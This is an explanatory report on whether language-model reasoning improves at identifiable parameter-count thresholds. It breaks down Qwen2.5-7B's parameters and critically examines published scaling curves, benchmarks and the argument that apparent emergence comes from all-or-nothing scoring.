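# Reasoning performance and parameter count in language models: where thresholds appear and which weights account for the gains

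## Parameters, model components and tests of reasoning

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers describe a model's size by its parameter count, which is the number of learned values, or weights, that the network stores. Larger models have generally done better on problems in mathematics and logic. This report examines whether reasoning performance crosses identifiable thresholds as models gain parameters, and which parameters account for the improvement.

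Nobody has found a parameter count at which language models in general begin to reason. Scores on particular tests do rise steeply over particular ranges of size, and researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. But the range depends on the training data, the training method and the scoring, and it can shift a long way. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained models of the GPT-3 family, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on school-level word problems. From the results they made what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of such problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024, has 7.6 billion parameters, less than a millionth of that number. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah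 and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from earlier work that it solves 91.7% after further training.

It is less settled which weights account for the gains, and no component has yet been shown to be where reasoning happens. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, hypothesise that the output projection matrices of the attention mechanism are mainly responsible for reasoning. When they copied these matrices from a reasoning model into a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 2 problems in 30 to 6. The same change brought no notable improvement at 7 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on school problems by training only 13 numbers, which suggests that the weights already held most of what the task needs.

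### One layer of a transformer

A parameter is a number that training adjusts. Nearly all parameters are in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector (a list of numbers) into another. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, an embedding table first supplies a vector for each token. In Qwen2.5-7B, this vector has 3,584 entries, which is called the model's width. The vector then passes through 28 layers of the same shape, each with its own parameters. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

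Attention starts with three matrices, Q, K and V. Multiplied by a token's vector x, they give a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one (the softmax function), and averages the values in those proportions. Qwen2.5-7B does this in 28 parallel heads of 128 entries each. A fourth matrix, the output projection O, combines the results of the heads into a single vector of width 3,584, and the layer adds this vector to x. Shao and Wu write the calculation, leaving out that addition and some rescaling steps, in a form equivalent to:

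attention output = O [ softmax( (Qx)(Kx)ᵀ / √d ) (Vx) ]

Here d is the number of entries per head. Whatever the heads gather reaches the rest of the model only through O.

The feed-forward block has three matrices: gate (G), up (U) and down (D). The gate and up matrices each expand the vector from 3,584 to 18,944 entries. A function σ pushes strongly negative gate values towards zero, the block multiplies the two expanded vectors entry by entry (⊙), and the down matrix compresses the product back to the model's width:

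feed-forward output = D [ σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux) ]

Researchers who look for reasoning in "neurons" usually mean the 18,944 intermediate entries in each layer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts them by multiplying the number of layers by the intermediate width, which gives 530,432 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each neuron has 10,752 weights of its own, in one row of G, one row of U and one column of D.

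After the last layer an output head, one more large matrix, converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

### The parameters of Qwen2.5-7B

The whole model's parameters can be counted from these shapes by multiplication. Qwen's model card lists 28 layers, with 28 query heads but only 4 key and value heads, so K and V each produce 4 × 128 = 512 entries. *Reviser* (2026) gives the width, the feed-forward size and a vocabulary of 152,064.

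| Component | Matrix sizes | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks (gate, up, down) | 3 × 3,584 × 18,944 per layer | 5,703,204,864 | 74.9% |
| Query matrices | 3,584 × 3,584 per layer | 359,661,568 | 4.7% |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 3,584 × 512 per layer | 102,760,448 | 1.3% |
| Output projections | 3,584 × 3,584 per layer | 359,661,568 | 4.7% |
| Embedding table and output head | 2 × 152,064 × 3,584 | 1,089,994,752 | 14.3% |
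| Biases and normalisation weights | vectors | 333,312 | under 0.01% |
| Total | | 7,615,616,512 | |

Three quarters of the model's parameters are in the feed-forward layers. The output projections contain only about one parameter in 21, but that is 360 million parameters, so an experiment limited to them still has considerable freedom to change the model.

Published totals for the same model differ slightly. Morris and colleagues give 7,615,487,488, which is lower by exactly the 129,024 bias terms that the model adds to its queries, keys and values. Some of the counted parameters are unused. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens, some 400 fewer than the embedding table has rows. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the same excess in the previous generation to the demands of distributed training.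 The spare rows contain nearly 3 million parameters across the two tables.

The choice of which parameters to count matters little at 7 billion but a great deal in small models, where a threshold would have to start. The total count includes everything. A non-embedding count leaves out the embedding table and, in Qwen's usage, the output head, which gives 6.53 billion for Qwen2.5-7B. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists two counts for one eight-layer model, 92.9 million and 144.3 million. The 55% gap is about the size of one embedding table for a vocabulary of 100,000 at a width of 512. For the largest model in the same series, the gap is 8%. Many small models also use a single matrix as both embedding table and output head, and *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) counts such tied weights once. Even when counted once, the table makes up about 28% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's parameters.

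Mixture-of-experts models have both a total parameter count and a smaller active count, the number of parameters that process a given token. These models replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Yang and colleagues describe a Qwen2 model with 57 billion total parameters and 14 billion active ones, in which each layer selects 8 of 64 experts for each token and always adds 8 shared experts. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports 30.5 billion total and 3.4 billion active parameters for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a graph of accuracy against size, this model therefore appears about nine times larger if the researcher plots total parameters instead of active ones.

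A model with more parameters is not necessarily larger in every dimension. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so the larger model is wider but shallower. Training can also differ between sizes. Yang and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen2 model on 12 trillion tokens and the other dense models (those without experts) on 7 trillion. *Positions Are Not Facts* warns that comparing its own models "does not isolate scale", because they differ in architecture and training as well as in size. The same is true of most published comparisons between model families, and of some within them.

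### How the weights get their values

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more probable. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of one half. Pretraining for Qwen2.5 covered 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2, and included the data used for the team's specialised mathematics and coding models. Pretraining produces a base model, but its training data may already include many worked solutions before any training aimed at reasoning begins. Yang and colleagues, for example, mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2.

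Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same next-token objective on written examples. For reasoning, these are usually problems with step-by-step solutions, often written by a stronger model. Qwen2.5 was fine-tuned on more than a million examples of all kinds, including mathematical solutions and 70,000 new queries on logical reasoning.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a problem without a solution to imitate, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Morris and colleagues sampled four attempts per school problem and rewarded an exact match with the reference answer. If every attempt at a problem fails, the reward provides no information, so the starting model must succeed at least occasionally. The starting model has usually had some post-training already. For example, Alibaba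 had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the "untrained" baseline in the 13-parameter experiment, and put it through two stages of reinforcement learning, the first aimed partly at reasoning.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so the model can use earlier results in later steps. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned to write out its solution, but 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the answer directly. Any claim about the size at which models can solve such problems therefore depends on whether the researcher let them write out the steps.

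### What the tests ask

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) defines reasoning as drawing new conclusions from provided facts. Most studies measure it more crudely, by the share of multi-step problems on which the final answer is right.

GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school math problems built by Cobbe and colleagues, has problems that take two to eight steps to solve. One asks how many cookies each person eats if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies by 12 to get 96, and divides by 16 to get 6. The arithmetic is easy, but a solver has to know what a dozen is. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) made models do the arithmetic themselves, so their GSM8K scores do not measure quite the same thing.

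The answer key also contains mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems have serious errors, but one of their three printed sample problems seems to have one. Tina has 36 sodas; three guests drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 in total, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and gets 11, so a model that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong.

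AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is much harder. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites strong scorers from its earlier contests to answer 15 questions in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In the first problem in Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems*, Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops for t minutes at a coffee shop. The outing, including the stop, takes 4 hours if she walks at s kilometres per hour and 2 hours 24 minutes at s + 2. Contestants must find how many minutes it takes at s + ½. Subtracting the equation for one outing from the other eliminates t and gives s(s + 2) = 11.25, so s is 2.5 and the stop lasts 24 minutes. At 3 kilometres per hour, the walk takes 180 minutes, so the whole outing takes 204.

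AIME is attractive for automatic checking because a blind guess almost never succeeds, but its two versions a year contain only 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model 28.7 ± 4.8 on the 2024 problems, but 84.9 ± 0.3 on the 500 problems in MATH500. Shao and Wu record 23.3% on AIME for the same model, which they used as the donor in their exchange of output projections. The rise from 2 to 6 solved problems in that experiment is larger than this kind of noise, but not by enough to make repeating the experiment unnecessary.

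AIME scores also depend on knowledge. *The Price of a Second Thought* (2025) examined the AIME 2024 questions that a reasoning model got wrong and found that the failures were "often due to missing knowledge". A larger model that remembers more theorems could score higher on AIME without reasoning any better.

Saparov and He built PrOntoQA to separate reasoning from recall. A program generates a small set of rules and a question about them. One item states that every cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous, and that Fae is a cat, along with some irrelevant rules about mammals and vertebrates. It then asks whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true or false. The expected chain goes from cat to carnivore to not herbivorous, so the answer is "true". Because the sentences follow a simple grammar, the researchers could convert a model's chain of thought back into logic and check each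 step. For instance, "Fae is a mammal" is a valid step but leads away from the goal. They could also replace the true rules with false ones, or with rules about fictional things, about which a model has nothing to recall.

GPT-3 and its fine-tuned successor InstructGPT mostly produced valid individual steps, even in the fictional worlds. They went wrong when they had to choose among several valid steps, though much less often when the rules matched the real world. In these models, at least, what looked like deduction relied partly on remembered facts. Guessing yields about 50% on PrOntoQA, a true-or-false test, but far less on AIME, so a model needs a much higher score on PrOntoQA to be above chance.

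Finally, a score depends on whether the checking program can match the answer. A model that reaches 204 but doesn't state it in the expected form may score zero under exact matching, and training that only teaches the form will then look like a gain in reasoning. Some solutions also reach the right answer through flawed steps, as Cobbe and colleagues point out. The baseline can also be uncertain. Morris and colleagues give the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before further training as 76% in their text, but as 88.2% in a table whose baselines come from another group. Training 13 parameters therefore raised the score by 15 points from the lower baseline, but by fewer than 4 from the higher one.

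## Published curves of reasoning accuracy against parameter count

Some graphs of reasoning accuracy against parameter count show a steep rise, but it comes at different model sizes. A 2022 survey lists one ability that appears at 40 million parameters and another that appears at 540 billion, and later papers have proposed thresholds of 1.6 billion and 50 billion. Most of the graphs also put models from different developers on one axis, so a step in the curve may come from newer training data or a longer prompt as easily as from size.

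### The curves of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard definition of an emergent ability. On a graph, accuracy stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs well above chance. Wei and colleagues called such abilities unpredictable because extending the flat part of the curve would not reveal the climb.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) mainly plots performance against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Versions with parameter count are in an appendix. According to the paper, the two sets of graphs look alike because developers of dense models had mostly raised compute in step with parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, was already an exception, using about as much compute as the company's earlier Gopher with a quarter of the parameters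 (70 billion against 280 billion). Both scored well above chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

The threshold on the same test can differ several-fold between model families. On a mixture of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until 13 billion parameters, where accuracy jumped. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion for a similar jump. The points on these curves are also far apart. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 stayed at chance even with 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM rose above chance at 540 billion, but the next smaller PaLM had 62 billion, so the rise could have started anywhere between those two sizes.

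The survey also covers chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few problems with written-out solutions for the model to imitate. Among LaMDA models, only those with 68 billion parameters or more did better with written-out solutions than with bare answers on math word problems. On StrategyQA, whose questions need unstated intermediate steps, chain-of-thought prompting started to help PaLM at 62 billion. Asking for steps without giving worked examples helped GPT-3 only at its full 175 billion. Taken alone, these results suggest that a model needs some 60 billion parameters or more to reason step by step.

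The same survey contains evidence against that reading. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate results of eight-digit additions, the steps helped from 40 million parameters upwards, a size 1,700 times smaller. Addition is a narrower task than word problems, which must explain part of the gap. But Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on word problems, and it also did much better when it wrote out its solutions. Small models could therefore use intermediate steps by 2021, but they were bad at learning the method from a few examples in a prompt.

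Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the size at which an ability appears, and they noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement.

### A claimed threshold at 1.6 billion parameters

*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) tested 23 open models from six families, ranging from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Google's Gemma 2 with 9.2 billion. It concluded that reasoning improves significantly beyond a "critical parameter threshold" of about 1.6 billion parameters.

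The first test was CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It used 1,221 questions, with seven worked examples in every prompt. Accuracy ranged from 4.18% for the smallest GPT-2 to 75.92% for the largest Gemma 2. The threshold is based on the jump between GPT-2 XL, which has 1.54 billion parameters and scored 19.57%, and Stable LM 2, which has 1.64 billion and scored 43.00%.

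Those two models differ in size by less than 7%, but OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and Stability AI released Stable LM 2 in 2024. GPT-2's training data was 40 gigabytes of web text. Stable LM 2's came from several large web collections, along with code and mathematical pages. The additional 100 million parameters are unlikely to account for the 23-point gain when so much else changed.

A comparison within one family would remove most of these differences, but only two of the six families, SmolLM2 and Apple's OpenELM, have models on both sides of 1.6 billion parameters and so could test the claim. All the GPT-2 models and TinyLlama are below that size, and Stable LM 2 and Gemma 2 are above it. OpenELM goes from 270 million to 3 billion, but Hsiao and Dutta exempt it from the pattern on CommonsenseQA. SmolLM2 has models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion, with none between the last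 two sizes.

Formatting also affects the scores. The scoring program accepted only answers that used the phrase "So the answer is" followed by a letter in brackets. GPT-2 XL scored 19.57%, about what guessing among five options would give. The smallest GPT-2 scored far lower, which suggests that it usually failed to answer in the required form. Four models each gave more than 200 unreadable answers, which Hsiao and Dutta take as a sign that models below the threshold struggle with the format. But one of the four is Stable LM 2, the model just above the threshold. Its accuracy on readable answers alone is above 51%.

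### Six rules of deduction

The second test, PrOntoQA-OOD, extends the PrOntoQA problems of Saparov and He to six rules of deduction and again uses invented words. Hsiao and Dutta gave each model 100 problems per rule, and a script compared its proof with the expected one. Four of the rules need only two or three sentences:

- Implication elimination: every impus is not floral, and Alex is an impus, so Alex is not floral.
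- Conjunction introduction: Alex is earthy, and Alex is an impus, so Alex is an earthy impus.
- Conjunction elimination: Max is a hot impus, so Max is an impus.
- Disjunction introduction: Alex is an impus, so Alex is earthy or an impus.

The other two take longer. Disjunction elimination is proof by cases. If every A is a C, every B is a C, and Alex is an A or a B, the model has to assume each case in turn and derive that Alex is a C. For proof by contradiction, the model is given that everything that is an A or a B is a C, and that Alex is not a C. It assumes that Alex is an A, derives that Alex is a C, notes the contradiction, and then repeats the argument for B.

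Every model scored above 95% on the simplest rules, such as the two for conjunctions, so any threshold for them must be below 117 million parameters. For implication elimination, Hsiao and Dutta point to a modest rise from 68% in a 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 to 78% in a 270-million-parameter OpenELM, but this again compares two model families. The case for a threshold depends on the two longer rules. They contrast GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters, 0%) with a 1.1-billion-parameter OpenELM (53%) on disjunction elimination, and GPT-2 XL (0%) with the chat version of Stable LM 2 (22%) on proof by contradiction.

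In both cases the model at the bottom of the step is a GPT-2. GPT-2 models can read at most 1,024 tokens at once, so their prompts contained three worked examples, while the other models received eight. The results for much smaller models from other families do not fit the claimed steps either. OpenELM with 270 million parameters scored 41% on disjunction elimination, while a GPT-2 nearly three times its size scored 0%. This comparison does not prove OpenELM better, since the prompts differed, but it still undermines the threshold because the jump from zero disappears without GPT-2. The instruction-tuned OpenELM models, which received the same number of examples, went from 30% at 270 million parameters to 53% at 1.1 billion.

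The instruction-tuned OpenELM with 270 million parameters solved 11 in 100 proof-by-contradiction problems, although the paper describes models below 1.5 billion as failing to produce correct proofs. Stable LM 2 solved 22 in 100, but the gap is only about twice its standard error, and the models again come from different families.

Hsiao and Dutta set the "repetition penalty" to 0.0001 to prevent empty outputs, and this may have affected every score. In the Hugging Face software they used, a value of 1 is neutral and lower values favour tokens that have already appeared, so such a low value pushes a model strongly towards words in its prompt. This could help with the deduction problems, where the prompt contains nearly every word a proof needs, but hurt performance on CommonsenseQA, where a good explanation may need words that aren't in the prompt.

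### What fine-tuning did to the small models

Hsiao and Dutta then fine-tuned the six smallest models on 1,800 worked examples covering all six rules. Afterwards they gave these models only the question, without examples. All six scored above 90% on the four short rules. On the two longer rules the smaller GPT-2 models stayed at 0% for disjunction elimination, and the other four changed in all directions:

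| Model | Disjunction elimination, before | After | Proof by contradiction, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 19% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 13% | 0% | 3% | 42% |
| OpenELM-270M | 41% | 66% | 3% | 46% |
| OpenELM-270M-Instruct | 30% | 4% | 11% | 12% |

After fine-tuning, a model with 135 million parameters solved 42% of the contradiction problems, nearly twice the 22% that Stable LM 2 had reached with 12 times as many parameters. So 135 million parameters are enough to store what the task requires. The proofs follow a fixed wording, so the fine-tuned model may have learned a template without understanding the argument. But the larger models may have done the same, since their prompts included the template eight times.

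The table also shows that parameter count alone does little to determine accuracy. The two SmolLM2 models have the same number of parameters and both started at 3%, but after the same fine-tuning one scored 42% and the other 0%. Hsiao and Dutta conclude that fine-tuning works for short proofs but remains inconsistent for long ones. With only one training run per model, we can't tell how much of the inconsistency is due to chance.

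To explain why large models succeed, the paper compares attention in the smallest GPT-2 and the largest Gemma 2 on a single problem, which asks for a proof that Wren is transparent given that sterpuses are transparent and Wren is a sterpus. Gemma completed the proof. GPT-2 repeated a premise and ended with "Wren is a sterpus". Excluding the first token, 13 of the 16 attention heads in Gemma's last layer attended most to "transparent". Four of GPT-2's heads attended most to the first part of "sterpus", the wrong word.

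This attention pattern is consistent with the outputs but does not explain them. The two models differ 79-fold in size and also in training, and results from one problem cannot separate the effects of size and training. Hsiao and Dutta also did not alter the attention to see whether the answer changed, so attending to "transparent" may have caused Gemma's correct answer or only accompanied it.

### A 50-billion threshold from models of 8 to 13 billion

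Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, put a possible threshold about thirty times higher for a different kind of problem. A multi-hop task requires a model to combine facts from separate places. The model read invented documents about a person or company and had 50 guesses to find a password-like string, made for example from a child's name in one passage and a birth year in another.

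They ran each model alone and then as a team of its copies, which extracted facts, proposed hypotheses, produced guesses and learned from failed attempts. Each result comes from only 15 tasks, so the standard errors are mostly between 10 and 13 percentage points.

| Model | Active parameters | Alone | As a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | about 2.4 billion | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 33.3% | 80.0% |
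| Mixtral 8×7B | about 12 billion | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 13 billion | 6.7% | 20.0% |

Meta's LLaMA-3 8B did far better than the older and larger LLaMA-2 13B, probably because of its newer training. LLaMA-2 13B's main weakness was combining facts, which it did much worse than LLaMA-3 8B. The two models were closer at identifying the relevant names and dates, with LLaMA-2 13B finding 82% of them and LLaMA-3 8B finding 92%.

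Nothing in this table points to a threshold at 50 billion. From 8 to 13 billion active parameters, the team scores fall steadily. Steele and Katz obtained their estimate by adding one 70-billion-parameter result from other researchers to their own results at 8, 12 and 13 billion, and fitting an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = L / (1 + e<sup>−k(ln N − N₀)</sup>) + c

N is the parameter count, c is the starting level, L is the height of the rise, k sets how sharp the rise is, and N₀ is the logarithm of the parameter count at the midpoint of the rise. The curve has four adjustable numbers and the data has four points, so even a good fit would tell us little. Steele and Katz call the estimate "highly speculative" and offer it only as a hypothesis for experiments with models of 30 to 70 billion parameters.

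The printed results of the fit also have problems. N₀ is 24.2, which corresponds to 32 billion parameters, not the paper's 50 billion. Its 95% interval of 23.1 to 25.4 corresponds to about 11 to 107 billion parameters, but the paper gives 42 to 58 billion. With the printed values of L, k and c, accuracy rises only 8 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, from 39% to 47%, which is too gradual to be a threshold.

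Working alone, LLaMA-3 8B solved 80% of the tasks that needed two steps and none of those that needed four. There can't have been more than about five tasks at each level, but a drop that large suggests that the size a model needs depends on how many steps the problem has. Testing this would require models from one family and problems graded by difficulty.

### Accuracy by size within one family

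Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, provide both. Their problems give a set of premises and ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain, so guessing yields one third. They grade difficulty by counting logical operations, with a heavier weight for those that they expect to be harder:

difficulty = √(sum of weight × occurrences + 2 × number of reasoning steps)

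In the difficulty score, "and" and "or" have a weight of 1, "not", "all" and "some" have 2, "if" has 3, and "either … or, but not both" has 3.5. Under one of Zhang and colleagues' example rules, if Wynter's fur is dense, then either she is playful or her fur is soft, but not both. This rule adds 3 for the "if" and 3.5 for the "either … or, but not both". They tuned the weights so that the score would track the errors models make, which to some extent guarantees that accuracy falls as difficulty rises. The tuning does not affect comparisons between model sizes at the same difficulty.

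They divided the problems into nine groups and tested several families. Google's Gemma 3 has the widest range of sizes among them:

| Difficulty group | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 55.2% | 91.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 46.3% | 72.7% | 87.7% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 40.3% | 60.0% | 80.6% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 57.5% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| 5 | 38.2% | 55.5% | 61.5% | 69.7% |
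| 6 | 34.6% | 41.8% | 51.9% | 49.5% |
| 7 | 34.7% | 36.0% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| 8 | 32.1% | 31.4% | 44.2% | 41.9% |
| 9 (hardest) | 33.3% | 50.0% | 40.9% | 40.5% |

The steep part of the curve shifts toward larger models as problems get harder. In the easiest group, accuracy rises by 37 points between 1 and 4 billion parameters and hardly at all after that. In groups 7 and 8, the 4-billion model still scores close to chance, and the improvement comes between 4 and 12 billion. Whether the threshold for Gemma 3 appears below or above 4 billion therefore depends on whether the test uses only easy or only hard problems. The 4-billion model's 50% in the hardest group is an exception, but it may be due to chance in a small group, since the next two sizes score about 10 points lower.

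In the easiest group, the large gain in accuracy between 1 and 4 billion parameters is consistent with Hsiao and Dutta's threshold of 1.6 billion, but equally consistent with a smooth increase, because Gemma 3 has no model between those sizes. Even the 1-billion model scores well above chance in this group.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improve in nearly every group from 3 to 7 to 14 billion parameters, but the gains stop there. The 14-billion model scored 70.2% overall, against 68.3% for the 32-billion model, and did better in six of the nine groups. Zhang and colleagues infer that adding parameters does not guarantee better results on complex problems. If the scores come from the full set of 1,500 test problems, however, a difference of 1.9 points could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that more than doubling the parameter count brought no measurable gain on this test.

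Qwen3's results are even less regular, probably in part because the parameter counts include parameters that are not used for every token. The 30-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion one in seven of the nine groups. It is presumably Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, and its scores in groups 3 to 6 lie between those of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. This does not explain why the 4-billion model did worse than the 1.7-billion one in each of the four easiest groups (81.1% against 89.5% in the first).

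There are two reasons to treat all these numbers with some caution. Zhang and colleagues had limited computing power, so they ran the open models with weights compressed to about 4 bits each, which may hurt some sizes more than others. Models in the same family can also differ in training, as the Qwen2 models did. But these curves are still much better evidence about the effect of size than a curve that runs across families from GPT-2 to Gemma 2.

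The "phase transitions" in the paper's title are drops in accuracy as problems become harder, not changes at a critical parameter count. Model size affects these drops, but not in a regular way. Zhang and colleagues found two in the Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and one in those with 1 and 27 billion.

### Riddles, release dates and models of unknown size

In at least one test, model size did not predict accuracy. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on 201 Japanese children's riddles. The riddles rely on puns, on numbers read as words, or on taking written characters apart, and solving them usually requires abandoning the obvious reading of the question. On the 120 riddles that people also attempted, the human average was 52.9%. Models trained for reasoning averaged 17.6% and other models 7.6%. Only GPT-5, the newest model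 in the study, came within the margin of error of the human average.

Accuracy rose with release date across the models, but not with parameter count. Mizumoto and colleagues read this as a sign that training and system design can matter more than scale. Low scores may also partly explain the missing correlation with parameter count, since most models were near zero and a correlation is hard to detect when scores barely vary. The correlation with release date was still detectable, however. The riddles also test something narrower than deduction, because a model that splits Japanese text into unhelpful tokens will be at a disadvantage whatever its size.

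Models often wrote the correct answer in their reasoning but gave a wrong final answer. This happened in 48 of the 122 cases where xAI's Grok 4 answered incorrectly, and in 48 of 157 for DeepSeek-R1. A curve of final accuracy against size does not distinguish these cases from those where the correct answer never appeared, so it cannot show whether larger models are better at finding candidate answers or at choosing between them.

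All research on this question, including the riddle study, has a gap because companies that keep their weights private rarely publish parameter counts. The study's 38 models include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose sizes OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed. Any correlation with size must either leave such models out or rely on guesses. The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' logic test, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini scored highest of all the models in difficulty groups 6, 7 and 8. Its name suggests a small model, but it cannot be plotted against size without a published parameter count. The published curves therefore describe open models, most of them far from the best available, and cannot show whether accuracy still rises with size among the best models.

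## Whether a threshold lies in the model or in the scoring

A steep rise in accuracy with model size can come from the model itself or from how researchers score its answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains at least some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected. Later experiments support part of this argument, but they also found abrupt changes that remain under less strict scoring and showed that random variation in training can determine the model size at which a jump appears.

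### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts from the observation that the loss of a model family usually falls smoothly as the models get larger. For illustration, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use a power law, which can be written as:

loss per token = (c / N)<sup>a</sup>

N is the parameter count, and c and a are positive constants. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so that probability is e<sup>−loss</sup>, which rises smoothly towards one as N grows.

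An exact-match test gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors at different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is the single-token probability multiplied by itself L times:

exact-match accuracy ≈ exp[ −L (c / N)<sup>a</sup> ]

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent and use the formula as an approximation.

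The same calculation works for steps of reasoning. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and that one wrong step spoils the answer:

| Accuracy per step | All of 5 steps right | All of 20 steps right | Number of steps at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 69 |

A model whose per-step accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 halves its error rate on each step, but its score on 20-step problems rises only from 1% to 12%. On a test of 30 such problems, the weaker model would score zero about seven times in ten. A graph of the scores would show a flat line followed by a climb, even though per-step accuracy improved throughout.

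Under this formula, a longer answer moves the accuracy curve towards larger models without making it steeper, provided size is on a logarithmic axis. The steep part of the Gemma 3 curves moved in much the same way when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made their logic problems harder. The steepness depends only on a, which sets how fast the loss per step falls as models grow. If accuracy rises from 5% to 50% between one model and the next, the loss per step must have dropped by a factor of 4.3, however many steps there are. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore explain why small models stay near zero and why the rise comes late, but a jump between two models of similar size still requires a large change in the models themselves.

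Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way, because the model gets the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the mark from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for such a question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

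Schaeffer and colleagues first compared scoring methods on four GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy appeared to jump as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth.

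They also kept the strict score and generated more test problems. With the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This result is more convincing because the strict score gives no credit for wrong answers. But they tested only four model sizes. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a sudden change anywhere in that gap would look the same as a gradual one.

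Most other models with claimed emergent abilities were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used the published results of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They used an "emergence score" that divides the full range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring sizes, so a single large jump among small steps gives a high value. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics.

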